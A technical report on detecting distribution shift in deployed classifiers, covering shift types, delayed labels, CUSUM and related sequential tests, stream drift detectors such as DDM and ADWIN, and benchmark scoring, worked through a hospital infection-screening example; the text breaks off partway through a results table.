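# Detecting and attributing distribution shift in streaming machine learning

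## What shifts, and what a monitor has to decide

Distribution shift is a change in the statistical properties of the data that a deployed machine-learning model receives. A model's measured accuracy predicts its future accuracy only as far as future cases resemble the examples it learned from. Medical data, for example, can shift when hospitals change their scanners, populations age or diseases mutate. Some shifts leave the model as accurate as before, but others make it wrong more often. Because a classifier returns an answer even for unfamiliar inputs, its output may give no sign of the problem. A monitor compares the incoming data, or the model's mistakes on them, with a record of normal conditions and raises an alarm when the two differ too much.

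At each step t, the model f receives an input X and returns a prediction f(X). The true label Y may arrive immediately, later, or never. This sequence of inputs, predictions and labels is the stream. A loss function ℓ scores each prediction, and the simplest one assigns 0 to a right prediction and 1 to a wrong one. The model's risk is its expected loss, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X),Y)]. With this 0/1 loss, the risk is the model's error rate.

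The running example in this report is a classifier that screens 100 hospital patients a day for an infection. Its error rate is 0.10 for a long time, then rises to 0.20 one day and stays there. Errors on different patients are independent, and staff learn every label the same day unless the text says otherwise.

### Three kinds of shift

The data follow a joint distribution P(X,Y), which factors in two ways:

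P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

In a covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts sepsis and is then used on a much older population than the one in its training data. The risk of sepsis at any given age is unchanged, but most patients are now of ages that were rare in the training data.

In a label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, influenza becomes more common in winter. If patients with influenza have the same symptoms in January as in June, only the class frequencies have changed.

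In a concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, so the same input calls for a different prediction. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* describes a COVID-19 mortality model that was trained on patients from before vaccination and would dangerously overestimate the risk of death once most patients were vaccinated. If the inputs don't include vaccination status, two patients with identical records have different risks of death depending on the year.

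Any of the three can produce the running example. The figures below are invented, and the first row assumes that patients within each age group stay similar.

| Shift | What stays fixed | What changes | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | Error 0.05 among younger patients, 0.25 among older | Share of older patients, 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.75×0.05 + 0.25×0.25 = 0.10 | 0.25×0.05 + 0.75×0.25 = 0.20 |
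| Label | Model misses 0.30 of infected patients and wrongly flags 0.05 of the rest | Share of infected patients, 0.20 to 0.60 | 0.20×0.30 + 0.80×0.05 = 0.10 | 0.60×0.30 + 0.40×0.05 = 0.20 |
| Concept | The mix of patients | For one patient in eight, the probabilities of the two labels swap | 0.10 for everyone | 7/8×0.10 + 1/8×0.90 = 0.20 |

Someone who sees only the error rate cannot tell these rows apart, and the remedies for them differ.

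The definitions also overlap. By Bayes' rule, P(Y|X) depends on P(Y), so a pure label shift also changes P(Y|X). In the second row, the chance that a flagged patient is infected rises from 78% to 95%. The clearest usage is "label shift" wherever P(X|Y) stays the same, and "concept shift" only for changes in P(Y|X) that new class frequencies cannot explain. The literature uses these terms less consistently. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists at least seven names for a change in P(Y|X), including "real concept drift", "conditional shift" and "population drift", and the COVID-19 example above appears in its source under "data shift".

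Real shifts seldom fit a single category. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, point out that an epidemic changes how common a disease is while mutations and partly effective vaccines change its symptoms, which violates both the covariate-shift and label-shift assumptions. Even a simple change in prevalence may violate the label-shift assumption. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* argues that hospitals differ in the prevalence of a disease's causes. If pneumonia becomes more common because one microbe is spreading, the typical pneumonia patient changes too, and so does P(X|Y).

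In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) studied more than 40,000 patients at a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019, using yearly models that predicted death in hospital. They found covariate and concept shifts together, both associated with changes in the models' performance. A major source was the move from the ninth to the tenth revision of the international disease codes. This changed the inputs because the hospital described its patients differently, whether or not the patients themselves had changed.

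### How fast, and how much harm

Shifts also differ in how they unfold over time. An abrupt shift replaces one distribution with another at a single moment. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) uses "gradual" for a transition in which cases come from both distributions, with a growing share from the new one. If half of the patients in the running example come from the new distribution, the error rate is 0.15. Hinder and colleagues reserve "incremental" for a distribution that itself moves smoothly, but many writers do not make this distinction. A recurring shift brings back an earlier distribution, as each winter does. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* gives several health examples, including a slow rise in life expectancy and the rapid fall in deaths from an infectious disease after a vaccine roll-out.

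Whether anyone should act depends on the loss. Podkopaev and Ramdas call a shift harmful when the risk on the new data, R_T, exceeds the risk on the original data, R_S, by more than a tolerance chosen in advance:

R_T(f) > R_S(f) + ε

With ε = 0.05, the running example is harmful, since 0.20 is more than 0.15. A halfway point at exactly 0.15 is not.

The kind of shift does not determine whether it is harmful. In one construction by Podkopaev and Ramdas, two classes lie far apart and there is a large label shift, with the share of class 1 dropping from 70% to 30%. The calculated error of the classifier that was optimal before the shift rises only from about 2% to about 3%. In a second construction, they halve the distance between the class centres, so that the classes overlap, and start with class 1 at 25%. Label shift then becomes harmful, at a tolerance of 0.05, once that share passes roughly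 44%. For the sepsis model, there is no reason for an alarm if the new patients are mostly young adults, because the training data cover them well and their risk is lower and easier to predict.

### Labels that come late or not at all

The error rate is the most direct sign of harm, but measuring it takes labels. A bank learns of a fraudulent payment weeks later, when the dispute ends, and a loan default takes months to appear. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, write the availability of case k's label at time t as a product of two yes-or-no factors, whether its delay Δ has passed and whether anyone ever supplies the label:

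O_k(t) = 1[k + Δ_k ≤ t] · A_k

Labels may thus be immediate or delayed, and complete or partial, which makes four settings.

If the delay in receiving labels is unrelated to the model or the label, the measured error rate is out of date but otherwise sound. If labels in the running example take 30 days, the classifier makes about 300 extra errors on 3,000 patients before the first label from after the shift arrives. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested the effect of label delay on a simulated mental-health classifier, using a detector that fired when precision (the share of flagged cases that are truly positive) fell by more than 5%. The detector fired soon after the decline began when labels were instant, but it never fired within the simulated period when labels were delayed by months to years, which is realistic for mental-health outcomes.

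Missing labels do more damage when the model's own decisions determine which ones are missing. Suppose that, in the table's label shift example, only patients whom the classifier flags receive a confirmatory test. Before the shift, it flags 18 patients in 100, 4 of them wrongly, so the measured error rate is 22%. After the shift, it flags 44, only 2 of them wrongly, so the measured rate is under 5%. The true error rate has doubled, but a monitor using these labels would report that it had fallen by four-fifths. Labelling a random fraction of all patients avoids this bias, as Prati and de Faria note, but gives a smaller sample.

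### Counting a detector's mistakes

A detector consists of a statistic computed on the stream and a threshold. Suppose hospital staff count the errors among one day's 100 patients and raise an alarm at 16 or more. At an error rate of 0.10, they expect 10 errors, and the binomial probability of 16 or more is 0.040, so the rule, used once, is a valid test at the customary 0.05 level. If the error rate rises to 0.20, the probability of an alarm that day is 0.87. This probability of detecting a real shift is called the rule's power.

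On a stream the staff apply the rule every day, so they need measures that involve time. The average run length is the expected time to the first alarm when nothing has changed. For the sixteen-error rule it is 1/0.040, or 25 days. The detection delay is the time from the shift to the alarm. Here it averages about 1.15 days, and the chance of an alarm within two days is 0.98. A higher threshold lengthens both the average run length and the delay. CUSUM and related methods handle this trade-off far better than daily counts do.

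The false-alarm probability is stricter than either of these. It is the probability that N is finite when nothing has changed, meaning that the detector eventually raises an alarm. For the sixteen-error rule it is 1, because each day brings another chance of a false alarm and monitoring continues indefinitely. A detector can have a long average run length and still be certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

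All these measures require a definition of "nothing has changed". One definition is that the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution, but many tests need only the weaker condition of exchangeability, under which every reordering of the sequence is equally probable. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent, because each card dealt changes the odds for the rest. In the running example, the shift breaks exchangeability. For one patient from before the shift and one from after, the classifier is right and then wrong with probability 0.9×0.2 = 0.18, and wrong and then right with probability 0.1×0.8 = 0.08. The order of the errors therefore carries information, which a test of exchangeability is designed to detect.

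### Why a single-use test fails when repeated

A level of 0.05 means that one test, carried out once on unchanged data, has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the staff run an independent test at this level every day for 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 0.785

or 78.5%. The sixteen-error rule is slightly stricter and comes to about 70%.

Testing many features at once has the same effect. Checking 14 independent input features on a single day, each at level 0.05, gives a 51% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 0.512). Real features are usually correlated, which changes the exact figure but doesn't remove the problem. The mental-health simulation compared 22 features at every step and alerted when the largest difference passed a fixed threshold. Sporadic alerts appeared in the baseline steps, before any drift, and *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*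 found no relation between the alerts and the size of the drift that followed.

Pooling all the data so far, instead of starting afresh each day, does not fix this problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a stream of zeros and ones with a constant mean of 0.6 and computed a standard lower confidence bound for the mean, with a 10% error allowance, at sample sizes from 20 to 1,000. When they checked the bound once, at a sample size fixed beforehand, it was wrong no more than 10% of the time. When they recomputed it as data came in and counted a failure if it had been wrong at any point so far, the failure rate soon passed 10%. The problem is general, because the law of the iterated logarithm implies that the running mean of independent data will eventually differ from the true mean by more than any fixed number of standard errors. A valid threshold for continuous checking has to account for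 every look, as the anytime-valid tests are designed to do.

### The working parts of a monitor

Someone setting up a monitor must first choose whether to track the inputs, the model's outputs or, where labels exist, the losses. Hinder and colleagues consider a model's loss generally unsuitable for detecting drift, since the data can change without affecting the model's decisions. Podkopaev and Ramdas prefer the loss for the same reason, because they want to ignore such changes. Much of this disagreement is about what the monitor is for. An engineer checking a factory for faults wants to know about any change in the process, whereas a hospital using a classifier mainly needs to know whether the classifier still works. If its labels take a year to arrive, the hospital may still have to monitor the inputs.

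The monitor must then turn the signal into evidence, a number that grows as the stream departs from normal. In the running example, this number is the day's count of errors. For inputs, it is more often a distance between a recent window of data and a reference sample, converted to a common scale such as a p-value. A threshold then turns the number into a yes or no and determines how often false alarms occur. The threshold should be based on a stated target, such as one false alarm a year, and on the burden an alarm puts on the people who must respond to it.

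An alarm shows only that something has probably changed. Diagnosis means working out when the change began, how large it is, which cases it affects, and which of the three kinds of shift, or what mixture of them, caused it. The shifts in the table's three rows all produce the same alarm, but only the last means that the relation the model learned no longer holds.

Depending on that diagnosis, the response may be to do nothing, repair a data feed, adjust the model's outputs to new class frequencies, collect labels and retrain, or take the model out of service. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*, a review, describes an example of the last response from the COVID-19 pandemic, when a widely used sepsis-alerting system could not adapt to the changed patient population and had to be switched off.

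## CUSUM and the trade-off between delay and false alarms

The sixteen-error rule uses only one day's errors at a time. If the classifier makes 15 errors a day for three days, the rule raises no alarm, even though at an error rate of 0.10 the chance of 45 or more errors among 300 patients is well under 1%. The rule is an example of a Shewhart chart, which compares only the latest observation or batch with a limit. CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum") carries evidence forward from one prediction to the next. E. S. Page published it in 1954, a few years after Abraham Wald solved a simpler problem.

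### Wald's sequential test

Wald supposed that all the data come from one of two known distributions, p₀ or p₁, and asked how to find out which with as few observations as possible. Each observation u contributes its log-likelihood ratio,

z = log [p₁(u) / p₀(u)]

which is positive when u is more probable under p₁. The sequential probability ratio test keeps the running sum S_t = z₁ + … + z_t. It decides for p₁ when the sum reaches an upper threshold b, and for p₀ when the sum falls to a lower threshold −a.

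In the running example, u records only whether a prediction was wrong. An error adds log(0.20/0.10) = 0.693 and a correct prediction adds log(0.80/0.90) = −0.118, so one error offsets nearly six correct predictions.

*Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) reviews the theory of this test. The probability of wrongly deciding for p₁ is at most e^(−b), and of wrongly deciding for p₀ at most e^(−a). If a = b = 3, each error probability is at most 0.05. The test then needs roughly 60 to 75 predictions on average to tell an error rate of 0.20 from one of 0.10, whereas a test with a fixed sample size needs about 130. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, for independent observations, no test with the same error probabilities has a smaller expected sample size under either distribution.

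Unlike Wald's test, a monitor has to detect a change partway through the stream. While the error rate is 0.10, the sum falls by an average of 0.0367 per prediction, so Wald's test would soon accept p₀ and stop. Removing the lower threshold keeps the test running, but after 10,000 normal predictions the sum is about −367. Once the error rate doubles, the sum rises by only 0.0444 per prediction and takes more than 8,000 predictions to return to zero.

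### Page's reset

Page's solution is to measure how far the sum has risen above its lowest point so far:

W_t = S_t − min(S₀, …, S_t)

Whenever the sum reaches a new low, W is zero. Otherwise the low point stays where it was and W changes by the latest log-likelihood ratio. This gives a formula that needs only the previous value:

W_t = max(0, W_(t−1) + z_t), W₀ = 0

The detector raises an alarm when W reaches b. If W starts at zero, a correct prediction leaves it at zero, an error then raises it to 0.693, two correct predictions lower it to 0.458, and another error raises it to 1.151.

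The reset discards evidence that the shift had not yet happened. A year of good performance doesn't show whether the classifier broke this morning, so it shouldn't offset this morning's errors. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) derives the same statistic by maximum likelihood. W is the largest sum of log-likelihood ratios from any possible starting time k to the present, or zero if all these sums are negative. The time of the most recent zero therefore estimates when the shift began, which helps with diagnosis. The Page–Hinkley test, common in stream-mining software, applies the same idea to deviations from a running mean.

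### Adding up the possible starting times

The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure sums over the possible starting times where CUSUM takes the largest. It works with likelihood ratios and not their logarithms:

R_t = (1 + R_(t−1)) · p₁(u_t)/p₀(u_t), R₀ = 0

The 1 adds the present moment as a new possible starting time. In the running example, an error then doubles the total and a correct prediction multiplies it by 0.889. The procedure never resets the total, because the terms for old starting times that fit the data badly shrink towards zero. It is the limit of Shiryaev's Bayesian procedure, in which the shift has a small constant probability of occurring at each step.

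Whether CUSUM or Shiryaev–Roberts is faster depends on when the shift comes. *On Optimality Properties of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2007) proves that, for a given average run length, no detector has a shorter expected delay than Shiryaev–Roberts when the shift follows a very long quiet period. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) recounts an earlier analysis by Pollak and Siegmund of a continuous process with rare false alarms, in which CUSUM was faster for shifts at the very start and Shiryaev–Roberts for late ones. Most deployed models are closer to the late case, but the difference is small because both procedures have the same delay to a first approximation.

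### Lorden's criterion

To call a detector optimal, one has to say which delay it minimises. No detector is fastest for every possible time of the shift, because one that always raises an alarm at step 500 has no delay if the shift happens to come then. In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed judging detectors by their worst case. Let N be the time of the alarm and ν the time of the first observation from the new distribution. Lorden's criterion is

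sup over ν of ess sup E_ν[(N − ν)⁺ | u₁, …, u_(ν−1)]

The expectation is the average delay given everything observed before the shift. The essential supremum ("ess sup") takes the worst case over those histories, ignoring any of probability zero, and the outer supremum takes the worst case over shift times. The best detector minimises this quantity among all detectors whose average run length is at least γ.

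The least favourable history for CUSUM is one that leaves W at zero when the shift arrives, because W is never below zero and the alarm takes longest on average from there. W also starts at zero, so a single simulation in which the shift comes at the first observation measures CUSUM's worst-case delay.

Lorden showed that CUSUM is optimal in the limit as the average run length goes to infinity. Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is exactly optimal at any average run length of at least 1, as *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) recounts. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) states the exact result for a slightly modified CUSUM whose statistic can go below zero, but both versions cross any positive threshold at the same time.

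Lorden's criterion is arguably too pessimistic, since it conditions on the worst possible history. Pollak's alternative averages over all histories that have not yet caused an alarm and takes the worst case only over the time of the shift. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a later result by Moustakides that explains the difference in terms of an adversary who chooses when the shift occurs. Under Lorden's criterion the adversary can watch the stream, while under Pollak's the adversary knows how the detector performs but cannot see the data. The arrival of a new scanner or virus does not depend on the detector's current value, so Pollak's criterion seems more natural for the hospital. CUSUM is also optimal under Pollak's criterion, though only in the limit.

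All these theorems concern the true log-likelihood ratio. *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026) builds a detector on a substitute score. It does not claim that the detector is optimal, but computes a bound on the extra delay.

### Deriving the delay

To connect the average run length to the delay, we first find a threshold that keeps false alarms rare. When nothing has changed, the likelihood ratio p₁(u)/p₀(u) has an expected value of 1 (in the running example, 0.1×2 + 0.9×0.889 = 1). The Shiryaev–Roberts total R therefore grows by exactly 1 per step on average, and R_t − t is a martingale, a process whose expected next value always equals its present value. So R at the time of the alarm has the same expected value as the alarm time. Since R is then at least the threshold B, the average run length is at least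 B. CUSUM's e^W is only the largest of the terms that R adds up, so it can't reach a threshold before R does. A CUSUM with threshold b thus has an average run length of at least e^b, and setting b = log γ guarantees an average run length of at least γ.

The second step is to ask how long W takes to climb to b after the shift. Its average gain per observation is the expected log-likelihood ratio under the new distribution, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p₁ from p₀:

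D = Σ p₁(u) log [p₁(u)/p₀(u)]

By Wald's identity, the expected sum at the alarm equals D times the expected number of observations. Setting that sum equal to b gives

delay ≈ log γ / D

Lorden also proved that, for large γ, no detector can do better than this to first order.

In the running example, D = 0.2×0.693 − 0.8×0.118 = 0.0444. For an average run length of 10,000 predictions, or 100 days, the threshold is log 10,000 = 9.21 and the delay is 9.21/0.0444, or about 207 predictions, which is two days of patients. If labels arrive 30 days late, the alarm comes about 32 days after the shift, and a better detector could shorten that by at most two days.

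The delay grows with the logarithm of the run length, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 52 predictions. Smaller shifts take much longer to detect. If the error rate rises only to 0.15, the divergence is 0.0122 and the delay is about 750 predictions, so halving the rise makes the delay 3.6 times as long.

The formula is safe for planning, but it overstates the delay when false alarms are not extremely rare. Veeravalli and Banerjee compared a refined version of it, for Shiryaev's Bayesian procedure, with simulations. At a false-alarm probability of 0.12, the formula predicted a delay of 10.3 observations, and the simulated delay was 6.9. At a probability of about six in a million, it predicted 30.2, and the simulated delay was 27.6. In the running example, e^b is a very loose lower bound on the average run length. A threshold of 9.21 guarantees about 10,000 predictions but gives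 more than 300,000, and a threshold of about 5.6 is enough for 10,000.

The table compares detectors that all have an average run length of about 10,000 predictions. The CUSUM rows use an approximation that accounts for the reset and for how far W overshoots the threshold. The daily count assumes the shift comes at the start of a day.

| Detector | Delay after a rise to 0.20 | Delay after a rise to 0.15 |
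|---|---|---|
| First-order formula | 207 | 753 |
| Daily count, alarm at 18 errors | 137 | 422 |
| CUSUM designed for 0.20 | about 110 | about 350 |
| CUSUM designed for 0.15 | about 120 | about 300 |

CUSUM's advantage over the daily count is modest for the large shift and somewhat greater for the small one. Xie and colleagues note that the Shewhart chart maximises the probability of detecting a shift at the moment it occurs. It does well when one batch contains enough evidence of a shift, as a hundred patients nearly do here.

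An average run length gives little information about when false alarms occur. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, point out that a detector could often raise an alarm almost immediately and still have a long average, if its other runs are long enough. CUSUM's time to a false alarm is instead roughly exponentially distributed, so with an average of 10,000 predictions, the chance of a false alarm is about 10% in the first 1,000 and about 50% in the first 6,900.

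### When the new distribution is unknown

So far the detector has been designed for a rise in the error rate to 0.20. In practice nobody knows the new rate in advance, and a CUSUM designed for one shift can fail to detect another. With scores of 0.693 and −0.118, W drifts upwards only if the error rate exceeds 0.145. If the rate rises to 0.14, W still tends back towards zero, and the wait for an alarm grows exponentially with the threshold.

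The simplest remedy is to design for the smallest shift that matters. If the hospital sets its limit at 0.15 based on the harm it can tolerate, it can design its CUSUM for that rate. According to the table, this adds about ten predictions to the detection delay if the rate actually rises to 0.20. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a general theory of such robust tests, which are designed for the least favourable pair of distributions among those considered possible. These tests keep the simple recursion and, at moderate false-alarm rates, can detect shifts considerably faster than Lorden's more adaptive method.

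Lorden's method is the generalised likelihood ratio. It estimates the new distribution from the data, separately for each possible starting time:

G_t = max over k of sup over θ of Σ log [p_θ(u_i)/p₀(u_i)], summed from i = k to t

For an error rate, the best θ is the observed rate since k. If 30 of the latest 150 predictions were wrong, that starting time contributes 150 × 0.0444 = 6.7. For a broad class of distributions and every size of shift, the method achieves the same first-order delay, log γ/D, as a detector given the new distribution in advance. However, the best θ changes with each new observation, so in general the statistic can't be computed recursively, and the detector has to store the whole stream and go back over it at every step.

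A mixture uses a weighted average of the likelihood ratios over all θ instead of the ratio at the best θ. It has the same first-order delay as the generalised likelihood ratio for any shift to which the weights give positive density. Its guarantee on the average run length is exact, while that of the generalised likelihood ratio is approximate. However, the user must choose the weights, and a mixture, like the generalised likelihood ratio, has no recursion in general.

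The recursion works again if the hospital considers only a finite list of alternatives. It could run four CUSUMs side by side, designed for error rates of 0.12, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.30, and respond to whichever raises an alarm first. To keep the same guarantee against false alarms, it must raise each threshold by log 4 = 1.39, which adds about 31 predictions to the detection delay when the error rate is 0.20.

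Another way to limit the computation is to consider only starting times within a recent window. Lai showed that this preserves the first-order delay if the window is long enough, and the length required depends on the false-alarm rate. Too short a window makes small shifts hard to detect. At an error rate of 0.15, a window of 500 predictions provides on average only 500 × 0.0122 = 6.1 units of evidence, so reaching a threshold of 9.21 would require an unusually bad run of errors.

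### Kernel CUSUM

Error rates are easy to model because each observation is a yes or a no. For images or long patient records there may be no usable formula for either distribution. Kernel CUSUM, from *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019), replaces the log-likelihood ratio with a comparison between the stream and a reference sample. It uses a kernel, a function k(x,x′) that is large when two observations are similar. From two successive stream observations x₁ and x₂ and two reference observations y₁ and y₂ it computes

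h = k(x₁,x₂) + k(y₁,y₂) − k(x₁,y₂) − k(x₂,y₁)

This is the similarity within each source minus the similarity between them. Its expected value is the square of a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when both sources have the same distribution and, for a suitable kernel, positive otherwise. A CUSUM needs a score that is negative on average before the shift, so the algorithm subtracts a small constant δ from h and adds the result to a sum with the usual reset at zero.

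*An Evaluation of Real-time Adaptive Sampling Change Point Detection Algorithm using KCUSUM* (2024) illustrates the method on a normal distribution whose spread changes at observation 200. With δ = 1/40 and a threshold of 5, the alarm came at observation 225. This is a single run, so it is only weak evidence of how well the method performs.

This generality has drawbacks. The detector handles observations in pairs, which introduces extra factors of two into its bounds on run length and delay. It also needs reference data. A shift whose squared discrepancy is smaller than δ produces no upward drift, just as a rise to 0.14 produces none in the CUSUM designed for 0.20. The optimality theorems do not apply, because h is not a log-likelihood ratio. Other kernel detectors compare blocks or windows of data, and their performance depends on tuning choices such as block size and window length, as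 Bhattacharyya and Ramdas observe.

### What the theory assumes

The classical results assume that the distribution before the shift is known exactly. Veeravalli and Banerjee consider this reasonable when shifts are rare and there is time to estimate that distribution beforehand. But CUSUM is sensitive to errors in the estimate. If the hospital sets its threshold at 5.6 for a normal error rate of 0.10, but the true rate is 0.11, the average run length falls from 10,000 predictions to about 4,000. An estimate from 900 labelled patients has a standard error of 0.01, so a mistake of this size would not be unusual.

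Generalised likelihood ratios and mixtures can also estimate the distribution before the shift, if it belongs to a known family. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas assume nothing about the form of either distribution. They prove that a type of detector called an e-detector can still achieve a delay of log γ/D in the limit, if the shift comes late enough to leave plenty of normal data to learn from. Earlier detectors that made equally few assumptions could have delays that grew with the square root of γ. For γ = 10,000, the square root is 100 and the logarithm is 9.2, but the delays also depend on the constants that multiply these values.

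The theory also assumes that observations are independent, with one distribution before the shift and another after it. Lai extended CUSUM to dependent data by replacing each likelihood with its conditional likelihood given the past. The delay formula stays the same, except that the long-run average of the new scores replaces D. This extension requires a correct model of the dependence before and after the shift. Without one, a run of difficult patients on the same ward can raise the CUSUM statistic as a shift would, and false alarms become more frequent than the theory predicts for the chosen threshold.

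## Detectors that watch the error rate, and their record in benchmarks

CUSUM needs the normal error rate in advance and works best with a good guess at the error rate after a shift. Most detectors in stream-mining software need neither. They estimate the normal rate from the same sequence of right and wrong predictions and raise an alarm when errors become too frequent. All of them need the true label soon after each prediction.

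### The detection rules

DDM, the Drift Detection Method, dates from 2004. Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, designed it for a model that keeps learning, whose error rate should fall or level off while the data stay the same. Let p_i be the share of wrong predictions among the first i, with standard error

s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i)

DDM stores the values p_min and s_min from the moment when p_i + s_i was lowest. It gives a warning when p_i + s_i reaches p_min + 2s_min, and an alarm when

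p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 3s_min

A new model then learns from the examples that arrived since the warning. The rule assumes that errors are independent and that their number is roughly normally distributed, which requires at least 30 predictions.

Because p_i averages over all predictions since the start, a long history dilutes new errors. Suppose the error rate in the running example doubles after item 1,000, and every count equals its expected value. At the shift, p_min is 0.10 and s_min is 0.0095, so the alarm level is 0.1285. After 240 more predictions, 148 of 1,240 are wrong, p_i + s_i is 0.1286, and DDM raises an alarm. If the shift comes after item 10,000, the alarm level is lower, at 0.109, but 240 predictions at the new rate raise p_i by only 0.002, so the alarm takes about 640 predictions. After 100,000 items it takes about 1,900, because the delay grows roughly with the square root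 of the history's length. *Recurring Concept Meta-learning for Evolving Data Streams* (2019) notes this loss of sensitivity, which RDDM, a later variant, reduces by calculating the error rate over fewer predictions.

Early in a run, DDM has the opposite problem and raises false alarms too easily. If the first 30 predictions are all correct, which has a 4% chance at an error rate of 0.10, p_min and s_min are both zero and the next error triggers an alarm. Later, a rise in p_i of only about two standard errors above its recorded minimum may trigger an alarm. Chance can easily produce such a rise, because DDM records the lowest point so far, which tends to underestimate the true error rate.

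EDDM, the "early" version from 2006, uses the number of predictions between consecutive errors (*Implicit Concept Drift Detection for Multi-label Data Streams*, 2022). It adds the mean of these distances to twice their standard deviation and raises an alarm when the total falls below 90% of its highest value so far. In the running example, the distances before the shift have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 9.5. EDDM starts testing after 30 errors, when the standard error of the total is about a fifth of its value. A 10% drop is then well within sampling noise, and the 90% limit does not change with sample size.

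The Page–Hinkley test sums the deviations of each outcome u_i (1 for an error, 0 otherwise) from the running mean ū_i, less a small allowance δ:

m_t = Σ (u_i − ū_i − δ), summed from i = 1 to t

The test raises an alarm when m_t exceeds its lowest value so far by λ. With λ = 50, this takes roughly 50 more errors than expected from the running mean. The test assumes that the running mean represents normal conditions. The user has to work out what false-alarm rate a given λ produces.

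ADWIN, or adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent outcomes whose length varies. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced it in 2007. The algorithm tries many ways of cutting the window into an older part of n₀ outcomes and a newer part of n₁. If the two means differ by more than a threshold, it signals a change and drops the older part. With n = n₀ + n₁ and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁, the threshold is

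ε_cut = √(ln(4n/δ) / 2m)

This comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent, bounded values is likely to stray from its expected value. The inequality allows for the largest possible variance, which is wasteful when errors are rare. The practical version therefore uses the variance σ² observed in the window:

ε_cut = √(2σ² ln(2n/δ) / m) + 2 ln(2n/δ) / 3m

If nothing has changed, the chance that ADWIN makes a false cut at any one step is at most δ. This is a weak guarantee for a monitor, because at δ = 0.002 it ensures an average of only about 250 predictions before a false alarm, although in practice the average is far longer. The scikit-multiflow version (`skmultiflow.drift_detection.ADWIN`) tests the absolute difference between the means, so it can also raise an alarm when a model improves.

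HDDM, from 2014, uses Hoeffding's inequality too. Its first version, HDDM_A, picks one cut point and raises an alarm when the error rate after it exceeds the rate before it by

√(½ (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) ln(1/α))

where α is the chosen error allowance. This requires independent outcomes within a fixed range, but no particular distribution. The threshold is lower than ADWIN's because it makes no allowance for trying many cuts. HDDM_W, the second version, gives recent outcomes more weight.

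The table shows how many predictions each rule needs after the error rate doubles, again assuming that every count equals its expected value.

| Detector and setting | Shift after 1,000 items | Shift after 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| DDM, three standard errors | 240 | 640 |
| EDDM, 90% limit | 190 | 1,900 |
| Page–Hinkley, δ = 0.005, λ = 50 | 710 | 540 |
| ADWIN with observed variance, δ = 0.002 | 1,300 | 520 |
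| HDDM_A, α = 0.001 | 530 | 360 |

These settings produce different false-alarm rates, so readers can't use the table to rank the detectors. The table shows, however, that a long history slows DDM and EDDM, which average new errors with old ones. A long history helps the other detectors by giving them a more reliable baseline.

### How benchmarks score an alarm

A benchmark needs to know when each shift happened and which alarms to credit to it. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, count the first alarm within a fixed window after a shift as a detection. They ignore further alarms in the same window and count alarms outside any window as false. From these counts they calculate the true detection rate (the share of shifts detected), the false alarm rate (the share of credited and false alarms that are false) and the mean delay as a fraction of the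 window. Their overall score is

M₁ = detection rate × (1 − false alarm rate) × (1 − normalised delay)

A detector that catches 8 of 10 shifts, with 2 false alarms and an average delay of a quarter of the window, scores 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.48.

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar window, which for a gradual shift also includes the whole transition. It reports precision (the share of alarms that are right), recall (the share of shifts caught) and F1, their harmonic mean. Specificity and other measures that depend on true negatives are unavailable, because true negatives have no clear definition on a stream, where there are endless moments without a shift.

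Precision depends heavily on how rare shifts are. On a stream of 100,000 predictions with one shift and a window of 2,500, a detector that never misses a shift and has an average run length of 10,000 predictions raises about ten false alarms and one true one. Its precision is 0.09 and its F1 is 0.17. If shifts came every 10,000 predictions, its precision would be 0.57. Hospital staff who want to know how often they will have to investigate a false alarm need the number per month. Cerqueira and colleagues also measure false alarms per unit of time.

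### Results on real data with artificial shifts

Cerqueira and colleagues took seven real datasets, shuffled each one to remove any existing shifts, and introduced a single artificial shift at a random point in the second half. One kind of shift, a concept shift, relabeled every member of one class as another. Other kinds made one class rarer, rearranged the input features, or removed cases with high values of one feature. They tested both abrupt and gradual versions, with 50 trials for each combination of dataset and shift. The classifier was a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that keeps learning as labels arrive.

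Each detector was tuned for the best F1 on six datasets and tested on the seventh. The table gives averages for the label-swap shift.

| Detector | Recall, abrupt | F1, abrupt | Recall, gradual | Precision, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
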